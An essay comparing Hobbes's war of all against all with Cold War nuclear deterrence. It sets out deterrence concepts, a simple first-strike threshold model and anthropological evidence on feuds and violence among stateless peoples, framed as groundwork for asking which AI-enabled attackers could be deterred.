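# Why Hobbes's individuals could not deter one another, why nuclear states could, and which AI-enabled attackers can be deterred

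## What do Hobbes's individuals and the nuclear powers have in common?

Political philosophers use the term *state of nature* for the condition of people who have nobody strong enough to enforce peace among them. In the best-known account, *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that such people would live in a war of every man against every man, and that even those who wanted a quiet life would have reason to attack. Some people are stronger than others, but nobody is strong enough to be safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or with the help of others. *The State of Nature*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes on Hobbes, takes this equality to mean only that anyone might win a fight. Each person therefore fears the rest, and the most reasonable protection is to attack first, which Hobbes called *anticipation*. His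 solution was a sovereign, a ruler or assembly with enough power to keep everybody in awe.

Three centuries later, the United States and the Soviet Union were in a position that looks much the same. The Soviet Union tested an atomic device in August 1949, and both countries then built thermonuclear weapons, each able to destroy a city. By the 1960s each country could devastate the other, and neither had a ruler above it who could forbid an attack or avenge one. They armed, spied and backed opposite sides in wars elsewhere, but the Cold War ended without either having attacked the other's homeland. A reader of Hobbes would have expected each government to dread the other's attack and try to strike first.

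In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981), the international relations scholar Hedley Bull asked whether nuclear weapons would put states in the same position as Hobbes's individuals. He considered the extreme case, "a unit veto system", in which every state could instantly destroy every other, and thought that the world had not reached that point and might never do so. He also noticed that the effect of nuclear weapons so far had been quite unlike what Hobbes's reasoning would suggest. Many people took the new vulnerability as a guarantee of peace and found the absence of a world government easier to bear than before. In *Leviathan*, the fear of death drives individuals to submit to a ruler, but it had not driven the nuclear powers to do so, and they remained armed and watching each other.

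So the same fear seems to produce attack among Hobbes's individuals and restraint among the nuclear powers. Hobbes counted as war any period in which people are known to be ready to fight, and he compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. By that definition the Cold War was a war. The question is still why a standing readiness to attack should lead individuals to attack when it did not lead the superpowers to. Hobbes's account of individuals is also largely an argument rather than a historical record, since he himself believed that the state of nature had never existed over all the world at once.

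Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, writes in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021) that the Cold War "flattered deterrence". American threats may have kept the Soviet Union from attacking, or it may never have meant to attack, and the peace between the superpowers does not show which.

### Why the comparison matters for AI

Artificial intelligence has given this old comparison a practical use. Suppose AI systems made mass harm so easy that a small group or one person could do what once took an army. One might conclude that people would then be in the same position as Hobbes's individuals, and that only a version of his remedy, concentrated control of the dangerous systems, could keep the peace.

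The Cold War looks like a counterexample. No single authority controlled both sides' nuclear weapons, yet the two hostile governments stayed at peace with each other. Someone who distrusts concentrated power can cite that record to argue that divided power is safe enough, provided that each holder fears the others.

How much the record supports this depends on why the peace lasted. If the ability to kill one another was enough by itself, then Hobbes was wrong about individuals, and a world in which many people hold dangerous AI might be stable. If the superpowers had advantages that Hobbes's individuals lacked, then the Cold War is a good precedent only to the extent that attackers with AI would share those advantages. Working out which is true requires some terms, nearly all from Cold War strategy, though the ideas are familiar from ordinary life.

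### The terms

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an unwanted action. Freedman traces the modern idea to writing about crime. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham assumed that criminals are rational enough to weigh the penalty against the gain, and so proposed the word "determent". Cold War strategists added a distinction that is still used. *Deterrence by punishment* means preventing an attack by threatening to harm the attacker afterwards, and *deterrence by denial* means preventing it by making it unlikely to succeed.

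Hobbes mentions both punishment and denial in a single passage. He describes a man who knows that armed public officers will avenge any injury done to him, but who still locks his doors when he goes to sleep and his chests even while he is at home. The officers deter by punishment and the locks by denial, though Hobbes used the example to show what the man must think of his fellow citizens, children and servants. Patrick Swan's book review, *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives a modern version of the locked chest, in which a car owner fits an anti-theft device and leaves nothing valuable inside, making the thief more likely to pick an easier car.

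Denial and punishment correspond to two uses of force that Thomas Schelling, an American economist and one of the main theorists of nuclear strategy, separated in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). Denial overpowers, which works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Punishment hurts, which works only on a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose, and it changes what the victim does only if they can see it coming and avoid it. Prison can serve either purpose. A state that uses prison to keep criminals out of mischief judges its success by how many it has locked up, but if prison is meant as a threat, success means having to lock up few people.

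Nuclear retaliation is almost pure punishment. In Schelling's example, killing a hundred million Soviets would be useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially if they died after it. The threat could work only beforehand, by influencing the people who might order the attack. This makes punishment more fragile than denial. Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, a chapter in the same volume as Freedman's, reports that most classic studies judge denial more reliable. An attacker can see the troops in his path, but he may doubt that a defender would carry out a punishment that also puts the defender at risk.

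Two sides that can kill each other do not necessarily deter each other. Schelling explained why with two gunfighters in a Western town. Each can kill the other, but only the slower one dies. The quick draw is a *first strike*, an attack meant to destroy the victim's ability to hit back. If it works, the victim's power to kill did not protect him, and it may have given the other man a reason to shoot first. Schelling added that less deadly guns might have made both men more cautious, because a wounded man could still have fired. He would have had *survivable retaliation*, also called second-strike capability, which is the ability to inflict unacceptable harm after absorbing a first strike. A shopkeeper whose security camera stores its pictures elsewhere has a modest form of it, because a thief who smashes the camera can still face the police.

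Having nuclear weapons did not by itself ensure that a superpower could retaliate after a first strike. Freedman recounts that in the mid-1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed that a well-designed first strike against an opponent's nuclear weapons might leave the opponent unable to retaliate. Missile-carrying submarines, which are hard to find, later did most to remove that danger.

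Punishment also requires *attribution*, which means establishing who carried out an attack. Among states, Freedman places the difficulty of attribution in the "grey area" between a comfortable peace and serious fighting, where governments act through proxies or computer networks. A defender there can still make its systems harder to damage, but it cannot easily punish an attack unless it can identify the attacker with some accuracy.

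In deterrence theory, a *hostage* is anything an opponent values that retaliation could destroy. This is close to the ordinary meaning. Schelling notes that Caesar kept several hundred hostages from the tribes of Gaul that he did not trust, so that he could threaten those tribes without marching into their country. In the Cold War the hostages were whole cities, and nobody had to capture them because missiles could reach them. Similarly, when two drivers at a road junction both want to go first, each threatens the other with a collision, and one gives way because he values his car and his limbs. Schelling notes that the threat fails against a vehicle with nobody in it.

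Last, a *threshold* is a line that both sides recognise and expect to trigger retaliation if crossed. A speed limit is a threshold that can blur. Where the police usually ignore a few miles an hour over the limit, drivers learn that the real line is somewhere above the posted number, but they disagree about where. Freedman holds that deterrence works best with unambiguous "red lines" that have stood for a long time and protect vital interests. It works less well as people grow unsure where the lines are or whether anyone will respond to a crossing.

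Whoever draws a line makes a promise as well as a threat. Schelling insisted that an opponent must believe he will be spared if he complies, since a man who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to hold back. Mazarr goes further and treats some reassurance as part of almost every successful effort to prevent an attack. He warns that when a state deploys weapons to deter, it can convince its opponents that the state is preparing to attack, and so make war look more necessary to them. This problem is acute for Hobbes's individuals, because none of them can make a promise that the others have good reason to trust.

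### Four conditions

With these terms it is possible to say briefly when two or more parties who can destroy one another are likely to be held back by the threat of punishment:

1. The players are few, and each can identify whoever attacked it.
2. Each player could still retaliate after a first strike.
3. Each player has something it values that retaliation could destroy.
4. Both sides recognise the line whose crossing would bring retaliation.

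This list summarizes deterrence theory, most of which strategists worked out in the 1950s and 1960s. Nothing in *Leviathan* corresponds to it, but it is used here to compare Hobbes's individuals with the nuclear powers on the same terms. The second condition comes from the argument over first strikes that the RAND analysts began. The third follows from Schelling's remark that anyone who wants to exploit the power to hurt must know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him". Freedman's chapter supports the fourth directly, and also the part of the first about identification. The requirement that the players be few is the least explicit in these texts, which mostly assumed a contest between two alliances.

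Mazarr divides the subject differently, naming three conditions for success: how strongly the aggressor wants to act, how clearly the defender has conveyed what it will protect and what it will do, and whether the aggressor believes the defender has the means and the will to carry out its threat. The list of four includes clarity and means but omits the aggressor's motive and the defender's will. This is a limitation, so meeting the four conditions makes it possible for a threat of punishment to work but does not ensure that it will.

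Mazarr uses Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an example of how a threat can fail. The Japanese government knew whom it was attacking and had a great deal to lose, but it had convinced itself that it could win. Mazarr attributes this to wishful thinking by leaders who had in effect already decided that they must act. However, a missing condition for deterrence does not by itself mean that an attack will follow, since most states with a military advantage over another state never start a war with it. It means that if someone does want to attack, fear of retaliation may not stop them.

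## Why would Hobbes's individuals strike first rather than deter each other?

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes derives the war of every man against every man from what people can do, what they want and what they have reason to expect of each other. Several paragraphs of this short argument bear directly on deterrence.

### From equality to anticipation

Hobbes thought the weak could kill the strong in two ways. One is "secret machination", such as poison or a knife at night, which works because the victim has no warning. The other is "confederacy with others", which relies on numbers. He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, apart from science, which few people have. His reason was that practical judgement comes from experience, and everybody gains experience at the same rate. He also jokes that every man's contentment with his own share of wisdom is a good sign that the shares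 are equal.

People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. When two of them want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, points out that Hobbes attributes this conflict to each person's realistic estimate of their chances and to a thing the two cannot divide or share, not to vanity or irrationality. They usually want it in order to survive, and only sometimes for pleasure.

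Hobbes then imagines someone who plants, sows and builds. If invaders have nothing to fear but "another man's single power", they will probably come with their forces united and take the harvest, and perhaps the farmer's life or liberty as well. So Hobbes recognised that a bigger threat might keep them away. But in the state of nature the farmer must defend himself alone, and an invader who takes the farm is then in the same danger from the next invader.

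Hobbes calls the resulting distrust *diffidence*. He recommends responding with anticipation, which means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until nobody else is powerful enough to be a danger. This is broader than a surprise attack on one enemy, and it includes subduing people as well as killing them.

Hobbes mentions only afterwards that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Because of them, those who would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" could not survive for long on defence alone. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called the two kinds of people dominators and moderates. Eggers emphasises that Hobbes introduces the dominators with the word "also", which implies that moderates would have had a reason to attack even without them.

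People also fight over reputation, which Hobbes calls glory. Everyone wants others to value him as highly as he values himself, and people with no ruler over them will kill each other over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". This violence is partly a deterrent. Hobbes says that an insulted man hurts the offender to get more respect from him and, "by the example", from everyone else. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) argue in *Unravelling into war* that a reputation for weakness or mercy would attract attackers, while a record of victory and brutality might repel them. So Hobbes's individuals do try to deter one another, but a man who succeeds in looking dangerous also gives his neighbours a reason to get rid of him.

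Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, considers the mixture of motives a strength of the theory. Many earlier writers had thought people were basically competitive, or timid, or proud. Hobbes could reply that any of these views leads to conflict. He could add that conflict comes sooner in a mixed population, because timid people have more to fear when competitive and proud people are around.

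### Why being able to kill is not enough

None of this yet explains why *equal* vulnerability should lead to war. If anyone might kill anyone, each person has a reason to leave the others alone. Two people who wanted to live and expected to die in a fight would be unlikely to start one.

Hobbes claims that anyone can kill anyone, but deterrence depends on whether a victim can still kill his attacker after being attacked. A man needs his body to retaliate, so whoever kills him in his sleep also destroys his means of retaliation and has nothing more to fear from him, even if the two were equally vulnerable beforehand. The slower gunfighter in Schelling's example at least had a chance to draw. The equality Hobbes starts from rests partly on surprise, which also takes away the victim's chance to retaliate.

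Spinoza, a younger contemporary of Hobbes, was more explicit about the physical facts. In *Political Treatise*, he calls a person his own master for as long as he can fend off every force and avenge any injury. These conditions resemble the modern ideas of deterrence by denial and by punishment. He thinks nobody in the state of nature can meet them for long, because one person cannot guard against all the others. In the third chapter, he writes that two states stand to each other as two men do in the state of nature, except that a state can take precautions against being overpowered. A man cannot, because he must sleep every day, is often ill or grieving, and eventually grows old.

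Spinoza's list was meant to explain why states are more secure than people, but it is also relevant to retaliation. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is helpless for a third of his life, and an enemy can attack him then. Illness and grief add to that time. Even a frightening man's threats lose their force when he grows old, and a patient enemy can wait until then.

Companions would help, but not enough to make a man safe. They could keep watch while he slept, if he trusted them, and those who survived an attack could avenge those who did not. But Hobbes argues in chapter 17 of Leviathan that when groups are small, a few extra men on one side are enough to decide the fight, which encourages invasion. No fixed number makes a group safe, because its size must be judged against the enemy it fears, and it must be large enough that the odds do not tempt him to attack. Even a great multitude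 is not protected if its members all follow their own judgement, since they will get in each other's way and then fight among themselves once the common enemy has gone.

Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, reports Kavka's objection that attacking first is not always rational, because the attacker shows that he is especially dangerous and so becomes the person everybody else should eliminate first. The objection is good when the attack is open. It is weaker when the attack is by secret machination, since the survivors may not know whom to blame, and among people who already regard every stranger as dangerous. Its force depends largely on how much people see and how much they tell each other, and Hobbes says little about either.

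### What the game theorists assume about motives

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Philosophers have used it since the 1960s to check whether Hobbes's conclusion follows from his premises, and much of their disagreement is about what his individuals want.

John Rawls and David Gauthier read the state of nature as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game each player does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, so both attack, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This reading requires that everyone would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live at peace with him. Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes's moderates do not have this preference, and that fear plays no part in the game. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would attack whatever he thought the other intended.

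If the same two people meet repeatedly, each can retaliate tomorrow for an attack today, so peace becomes possible without a ruler. This is a simple form of deterrence by punishment. Hoekstra explains why Hobbes's individuals could not rely on it. Such cooperation has to develop from early encounters in which little is at stake, but in the state of nature the first encounter may be kill or be killed. Killing the other person also reduces one's own future risk. There may then be no second encounter, and anyone who suspects this will treat the first as the last. Schaefer and Sohn add that if the encounters could go on forever, so many outcomes would be stable that game theory could not be used to predict either war or peace.

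Moehler prefers an *assurance game*, in which both players like peace best and attack only because they cannot be sure of each other. In his example, mutual peace is worth 4 to each player and mutual attack is worth 0. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the victim gets −2. With these payoffs, even a person who prefers peace will attack if he thinks the chance of being attacked is above one-third.

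An assurance game makes distrust the cause of war, which suits Hobbes's talk of diffidence. Schaefer and Sohn object that peace is also a stable outcome of the game, so Hobbes's war does not follow. They add that players who all want peace could reassure each other by talking or by taking turns to move, and that the game has no dominators, although Hobbes plainly thought they existed.

Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, adds dominators to the distrust in a *Bayesian* game, where players do not know one another's preferences and reason from probabilities. Universal conflict can then break out even though most people would strictly prefer peace, because nobody can tell what kind of person he is facing. According to Schaefer and Sohn, the proof needs either a substantial share of dominators or people who set an arbitrarily high value on their own lives. They reject the second assumption,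 partly because Hobbes wrote that the pains of life can lead men to count death among the goods. If people value their lives highly but not without limit, a fairly small share of dominators is enough. In Peter Vanderschraaf's computer simulation, players learn from experience and tend towards universal war with only a tiny share of dominators, but stay at peace if there are none.

Schaefer and Sohn offer a model that does not require dominators. Its players care to different degrees about how much they have compared with others, and a stranger cannot see how much any of them cares. Trust unravels until everybody is at war. The result depends on people caring about their relative standing, as Hobbes was sure they do.

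Eggers doubts that any single game can represent the whole state of nature. When two people need the same thing and cannot share it, they are in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss and mutual restraint is not an option. These conflicts make everyone afraid, and that fear puts even people who have nothing to quarrel about in an assurance game. This reading seems the most faithful to the order of Hobbes's chapter, in which competition comes first and distrust grows out of it.

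In all these games, whatever the players' motives, a person who attacks a peaceful neighbour does better than his victim. This assumes that retaliation fails, which is reasonable if the victim is dead and has no avengers. If the victim in Moehler's example could always hit back, so that a lone attacker also got −2, a moderate would stay peaceful until he put the risk of attack above three-quarters, instead of one-third as before.

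### Fear on both sides

Two people may fight even when neither wants anything from the other. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) gives the standard illustration. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who is also holding one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot. He may also shoot because he thinks the householder expects to be shot, and so has a reason to fire.

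Hobbes's anticipation is one step of this reasoning. Schelling asked whether the steps could compound between two rational players who both understood their predicament, so that a "multiplier" effect made a small initial chance of attack larger. Each player would respond to the other's fear as well as the other's wishes. Sincerely wanting peace does not help either player if he cannot prove it in time.

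*Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2010) finds that being better armed only sometimes makes people more careful. It distinguishes predatory attacks, in which one side hopes to profit from a peaceful neighbour, from preemptive attacks, in which it fears that the neighbour will move first. In a version of the model where both sides know all the facts, more weapons always favour peace. In another version, the sides have different information, so neither can be certain what the other will do, a condition known as strategic risk. Adding weapons can then make peace either harder or easier to keep.

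When both sides have more weapons, attacking a neighbour becomes more dangerous, which discourages predators, but so does being caught by surprise, which encourages the frightened to strike first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel also find that unequal strength can make peace easier to keep when each side is unsure what the other will do, and that the prospect of outside peacekeepers may improve behaviour. Both results are consistent with Hobbes, who traced the war to equality and wanted a common power to end it.

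*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), a later article on the same problem, also emphasizes the advantage of moving first. It argues that if conflict does little harm and the first mover has a large advantage, each side becomes more willing to attack as the other does. Otherwise, a more aggressive opponent makes a side more inclined to hold back. For someone attacking a sleeper, the first mover's advantage is about as large as it can be. The harm is harder to classify as small or large, since one person loses everything and the other almost nothing.

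Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, argued that if a country needs a certain number of missiles to survive an enemy's first strike, a treaty that leaves both sides with very few may be more dangerous than one that leaves them with many. The number of weapons is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also considers how many would survive.

### A simple model of the decision

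A small model puts these points together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured the quantities for Hobbes's individuals. One person has to decide whether to strike another or to wait. The decision depends on five things:

- *r*, the chance that someone punishes the attacker
- *D*, the attacker's loss from that punishment
- *G*, the gain from a strike that goes unpunished
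- *L*, the loss from being struck
- *p*, the chance that the other side attacks

If he strikes, he loses *D* with probability *r* and gains *G* otherwise, so on average he gets (1 − *r*)*G* − *rD*. If he waits, he loses *L* with probability *p* and otherwise stays as he was, so on average he gets −*pL*. Striking pays when the first amount is greater than the second, which happens when *p* exceeds

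*p\** = [*rD* − (1 − *r*)*G*] / *L*

This *p\** is the *strike threshold*, meaning how likely one must think an attack is before striking first is the better choice. Suppose *D* and *L* are both 100, representing death, and *G* is 5, a modest gain. If surprise nearly always works, so that *r* is 0.05, the threshold is 0.25%, and a man should attack his neighbour if he thinks the chance of being attacked is more than one in 400. If the people, their weapons and their fear of death are the same but retaliation is nearly certain, with *r* at 0.99, the threshold is 98.95%, and he should wait unless he is almost sure that an attack is coming.

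| Chance of punishment (*r*) | Threshold if *G* = 0 | Threshold if *G* = 5 | Threshold if *G* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.25% | below zero |
| 0.50 | 50% | 47.5% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98.95% | 98.8% |

The column for *G* = 0 describes a perfect moderate, who wants nothing that his neighbour has. When punishment is unlikely, he still attacks if he sees more than a one in twenty chance that his neighbour is a threat. The column for *G* = 20 describes someone who enjoys conquest or is very greedy. At *r* = 0.05 his threshold is below zero, so he attacks even a neighbour he knows to be harmless, which is predation in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's sense. At *r* = 0.99 he behaves almost exactly like the moderate. In this model, motives matter a great deal when retaliation is unlikely, but very little when it is nearly certain.

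Deadlier weapons raise the threshold, but when *D* and *L* are equal it always stays below *r*. With *r* at 0.05 and *G* at 5, multiplying both *D* and *L* by ten raises the threshold only from 0.25% to about 4.5%, and no further increase can bring it to 5%. If the new weapons also make surprise more effective, *r* falls and the threshold falls with it.

A version of Schelling's multiplier also appears when the model is applied to a crowd. With *r* still at 0.05 and *D* and *L* at 100, suppose that out of every hundred people, two would gain 6 from an unpunished strike, three would gain 4, and ninety-five would gain only 1. The two have a threshold below zero and attack anyone. A stranger therefore has about a 2% chance of being an attacker, which is above the 1.2% threshold of the three, so they attack as well. That raises the chance to 5%, which is above the 4.05% threshold of the remaining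 ninety-five, so they attack too. If the three had also stood to gain only 1, the other ninety-eight would all have stayed peaceful. With *r* at 0.99, nobody would have attacked.

In the model, a person can only strike or wait, whereas a real person could also hide, flee, negotiate, submit or strengthen his defenses. The model leaves out the possibility that a failed strike provokes an attack that would not otherwise have come. It also treats death as equally bad for everyone, though some people would rather die than ignore an insult and others no longer care whether they live. Because *r* and *p* are the chances as the attacker sees them, a confident man may act on an *r* that is far too low. Even with *r* at 0.99, someone convinced by a false alarm that an attack is under way would do better to strike.

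The chance *p* must also refer to a period of time. A one-in-a-thousand risk of attack each day adds up to about 31% over a year, so a threshold that seems comfortable for one night may not be comfortable for a lifetime. This favours Hobbes, who defined war by how long people stay ready to fight. Against this, Kavka argued that in a world of more than two people, killing one neighbour removes one danger but may create others. The formula leaves out these new enemies unless *r* includes them.

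The result therefore depends mostly on *r*, which the model takes as given. Hobbes's argument requires *r* to be low, and it surely is for a person asleep and alone. Relatives and allies who would reliably take revenge would raise it, and how much they did so among people without a state is an empirical question.

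## Did people without a state really fail to deter each other?

In *War in Human Civilization* (2006), the Israeli military historian Azar Gat thinks that people without a state often did fail to deter each other, for a reason close to Hobbes's. When animals kill members of their own species, most of the victims are young. Adults are fairly safe from each other because an attacker risks injury, which Gat calls mutual deterrence. An adult animal's weapons are part of its body, so it is always armed, and its sharp senses make it hard to surprise. Humans, however, rely on weapons that they put down, so a man who has left his spear by the fire is easy to kill, perhaps with one blow.

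In a passage quoted in the Pomona College notes, Gat borrows a term from nuclear strategy and names "first-strike capability" as the main threat to deterrence among humans. People without a state rarely fought seriously in the open, where both sides could get hurt. They preferred to catch an enemy unarmed, but "the helpless victim of today's raid was himself the raider tomorrow", so grown men suffered most of the deaths. In the model from the previous section, a man's chance of punishment *r* was high if he attacked an armed enemy face to face and low if he came at night.

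Humans differ from other animals in this respect only by degree. Chimpanzees also kill adults they catch by surprise, and Gat (2015) cites field studies that found a great deal of killing within animal species. His point about weapons and surprise does not depend on humans being unique.

### How many people died violently

Gat suggested that in the state of nature about 15% of adults, and about 25% of men, may have died by violence. He inferred these averages from estimates for particular peoples and burial sites, including the following.

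| People or site | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Murngin, northern Australia | 200 of 700 men killed in 20 years |
| Tiwi, northern Australia | at least 10% of men killed in one decade |
| Blackfoot, North American plains | 50% shortage of men in 1805, 33% in 1858 |
| Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic | 1 person in 1,000 killed each year |
| Yanomamo, Amazon | 24% of men and 7% of women died violently |
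| Waorani, Ecuadorian Amazon | over 60% of adult deaths across five generations |
| Prehistoric cemetery, Illinois | 16% of the dead |

The Pomona notes call the averages a back-of-the-envelope conjecture, and the figures in the table are not all comparable. Some count deaths over a decade or two, others give the share of all deaths, and the Blackfoot figure is a shortage of men, which could have other causes. The Yanomamo and Waorani grow crops, and by 1805 the Blackfoot had horses and guns that first came from Europeans. In his later article, Gat says that several broad surveys found violent death rates "as high as" 25% of men and 15% of adults, which sounds more like an upper limit than an average.

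Critics also object to the choice of cases. According to *War Is Not Part of Human Nature*, in Scientific American, figures such as 25% come from burial sites already known for their many wounded skeletons, while the popular press ignores the many excavations that found no sign of violence. The article argues that checking every report from one region and period gives a much more peaceful picture.

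Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, tried to avoid this problem by not choosing the cases themselves. They started from the standard cross-cultural sample, a list of societies that anthropologists use for comparisons, and applied other researchers' published criteria to select the nomadic hunter-gatherers who lived in small bands. This left 21 societies, and they recorded every killing in the earliest good descriptions of each.

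Fry and Söderberg found 148 lethal events, 69 of them among the Tiwi. Three societies had none, and the median society had four. In the 135 events where the numbers of killers and victims were clear, 55% had one killer and one victim, 23% had several killers and one victim, and 22% had several of both. Fifty events came from disputes between groups, but 38 of those were also among the Tiwi. Only two events were about borders or resources. They concluded that most of the killings were homicides, a few were feuds and a minority were war.

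This is good evidence that mobile foragers did not constantly make war as groups, but Hobbes's war is between individuals, and one man killing another over a woman or an insult is close to what he describes in chapter 13. Fry and Söderberg also counted killings without dividing by population or number of years, so four killings in a society could mean a low risk of being killed or a high one. Their reasons for expecting little war are a stronger objection to Hobbes. Foragers had few goods worth stealing and could move apart when they quarrelled, whereas Hobbes's farmer could not leave without losing his harvest and house.

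The economist Samuel Bowles replied the day the study appeared. His *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013) gives four reasons why the sample probably understates killing between groups. The sample leaves out hunter-gatherers who lived in settled communities and makes no use of archaeology. The descriptions date from a period of unusually stable climate, when groups had time to work out ways to avoid conflict. All 21 societies were also under at least the formal authority of a state when anthropologists described them. This last objection matters most here, because people whom a colonial government may punish for killing are not in the state of nature.

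Bowles estimates from archaeological and ethnographic evidence that about 14% of all deaths came from conflict between groups. Fry and Söderberg had objected that earlier estimates included massacres of indigenous people by ranchers and settlers. Bowles answers that only two of his 23 cases include deaths in conflicts with people who were not hunter-gatherers, and that removing both lowers the figure to 13%.

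Even the high estimates fall well short of everybody fighting everybody. If 15% of adults died violently over thirty years of adult life, the risk was about half a percent a year, so on an ordinary day nearly everyone left their neighbours alone. We can't tell from a death rate whether they did so because they feared retaliation, felt affection for their neighbours or had nothing to fight about. What happened after someone was killed is more useful evidence.

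### The feud

In a feud, a dead man's relatives have a duty to avenge him. Killing him does not disable his brothers, so they can still retaliate, whereas a solitary person has no one to avenge him. Fry and Söderberg's sample has many cases of such retaliation. In 17 events the killers took revenge on a particular person for an earlier killing, and in another 17, all among the Tiwi, one clan sought revenge on another.

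The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard documented one such system among the Nuer, a cattle-herding people of southern Sudan who numbered about 300,000 and had no government or courts (*The Nuer of the Southern Sudan*, 1940). A man who had killed another went at once to a ritual specialist, the "leopard-skin chief", who cut the killer's arm so that the blood flowed. Until then the killer could not eat or drink. He usually stayed in the chief's home, a sanctuary, because he feared vengeance. Over the following months the chief persuaded the killer's relatives to offer compensation, which until shortly before the study was forty or fifty cattle, and pressed the dead man's relatives to take it.

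The chief could not judge the case or compel anyone. He threatened to curse the bereaved family if they refused the cattle, but everyone expected the threat, and it let the family accept without losing face. The killer's close relatives in the male line shared the danger and the debt with him, an arrangement called group liability.

Within a small area, this system met all four conditions for deterrence. A killer normally identified himself. The British anthropologist Max Gluckman adds in *The Peace in the Feud* (1955) that the Nuer considered hiding a killing a terrible offence, because they believed it exposed the whole district to supernatural disaster. That belief discouraged the "secret machination" on which Hobbes's argument partly relies. The victim's relatives could retaliate after his death, and the killer's relatives and cattle were in effect hostages. The Nuer also recognised thresholds.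 Men of the same village fought each other with clubs, while men of different villages used spears, and a killing within the tribe had a customary price.

Drawing on Evans-Pritchard's books, Gluckman argued that divided loyalties help people with no government keep some order in spite of their quarrels. A Nuer man could not marry within his clan, so his wife and his mother came from other groups, which gave him reasons to stay on good terms with their families. His mother's brother could curse his cattle and crops. Relatives in the male line were also often scattered, and some lived among people with whom the family was now at feud. Gluckman supposes, though Evans-Pritchard does not mention it, that the danger to these men made their relatives keener to settle. Neighbours also had to share water and cross each other's land in the dry season. Every group therefore included people who would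 lose by a long feud.

His clearest case is from Elizabeth Colson's work among the Tonga of Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia. A man of the Antelope clan killed a man of the Lion clan, and the Lions broke off relations with the Antelopes living near them. Women who had married into the other clan could no longer live with their husbands or cook for them. Then the child of an Antelope woman and a Lion man died, and a diviner said the murdered man's ghost had caused it because nobody had paid for his death. The mother pressed her male relatives to settle, in-laws carried the offer, and the Antelopes promised cattle. But the British had already imprisoned the killer, so the case is better evidence that marriage ties helped end a quarrel than that fear of revenge prevented killings.

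### When vengeance failed to keep the peace

Hobbes knew that people have families and allies, but he doubted that small groups could protect anyone. He also argued in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that allies fall out when some of them consider a man a friend and others consider him an enemy. Gluckman saw the same division among the Nuer and credited it with keeping the peace.

Evans-Pritchard's account of the Nuer suggests that the answer depends on distance. Within a village, people settled killings quickly because everybody could see that revenge would make life together impossible. Villages in the same district feuded for a time but eventually had to settle. Between large sections of a tribe, the relatives lived too far apart to take revenge easily or to need peace, so unsettled feuds accumulated. Between tribes, nobody offered or asked for compensation, and the only redress was war. The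 Nuer also raided their neighbours, the Dinka, very often. Even within a tribe, a feud could break out again after compensation was paid, because the grievance remained.

Among the Tiwi, revenge was frequent and did not stop the killing. Fry and Söderberg found that 27 of the 69 Tiwi events belonged to seven strings of linked killings, while the other twenty societies had only two such strings between them. Revenge was also very likely among the Waorani, yet according to Gat, feuding and warfare caused most of their adult deaths, the highest rate of violent death in his survey.

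Retaliation can be nearly certain and still fail to deter if the people who suffer it see it as a new injury that calls for another killing. Group liability can make this worse, because a man who has harmed nobody may be killed for something his cousin did, which gives him his own reason to strike first. It breaks Schelling's rule that a threat must include a promise to spare those who comply. Among the Nuer, compensation in cattle let both families end the exchange without either having to see it as a defeat, an option that relatives lack if they can only answer a death with another death.

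### Killing from fear in Newark

Residents of a modern city may doubt that its police and courts will protect them. The economists Brendan O'Flaherty and Rajiv Sethi studied one such city, Newark, New Jersey, and argue in *Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones* (2010) that many people there killed to avoid being killed. Newark had 105 murders in 2006, up from 58 in 2000. At the national rate it would have had 16.

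Between 2000 and 2007, gun homicides rose from 41 to 84, although shootings fell by about 9%. More than three-quarters of the rise came from a higher chance that someone who was shot would die. The gunmen used larger calibres, fired more shots and aimed better, which suggests that they were trying harder to kill.

In O'Flaherty and Sethi's model, two people in a dispute do not know how willing the other is to kill. A few people gain from killing and most do not, but most would rather kill than die. Each can stay unarmed, choose a cheap weapon or pay for a deadlier one. When some people choose the deadlier weapon, everyone else is in more danger, so more of them choose it too. In one example, dying is a loss of 20 and killing somebody is an average loss of 1.03. An unarmed person's chance of dying in a dispute can then settle at 18%, 23% or 60%. If the average loss from killing falls to 1.02,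 only the 60% outcome remains, and raising it back to 1.03 may not restore the safer ones. In the model, shootings can fall while murders rise, because people who are killed cannot shoot back.

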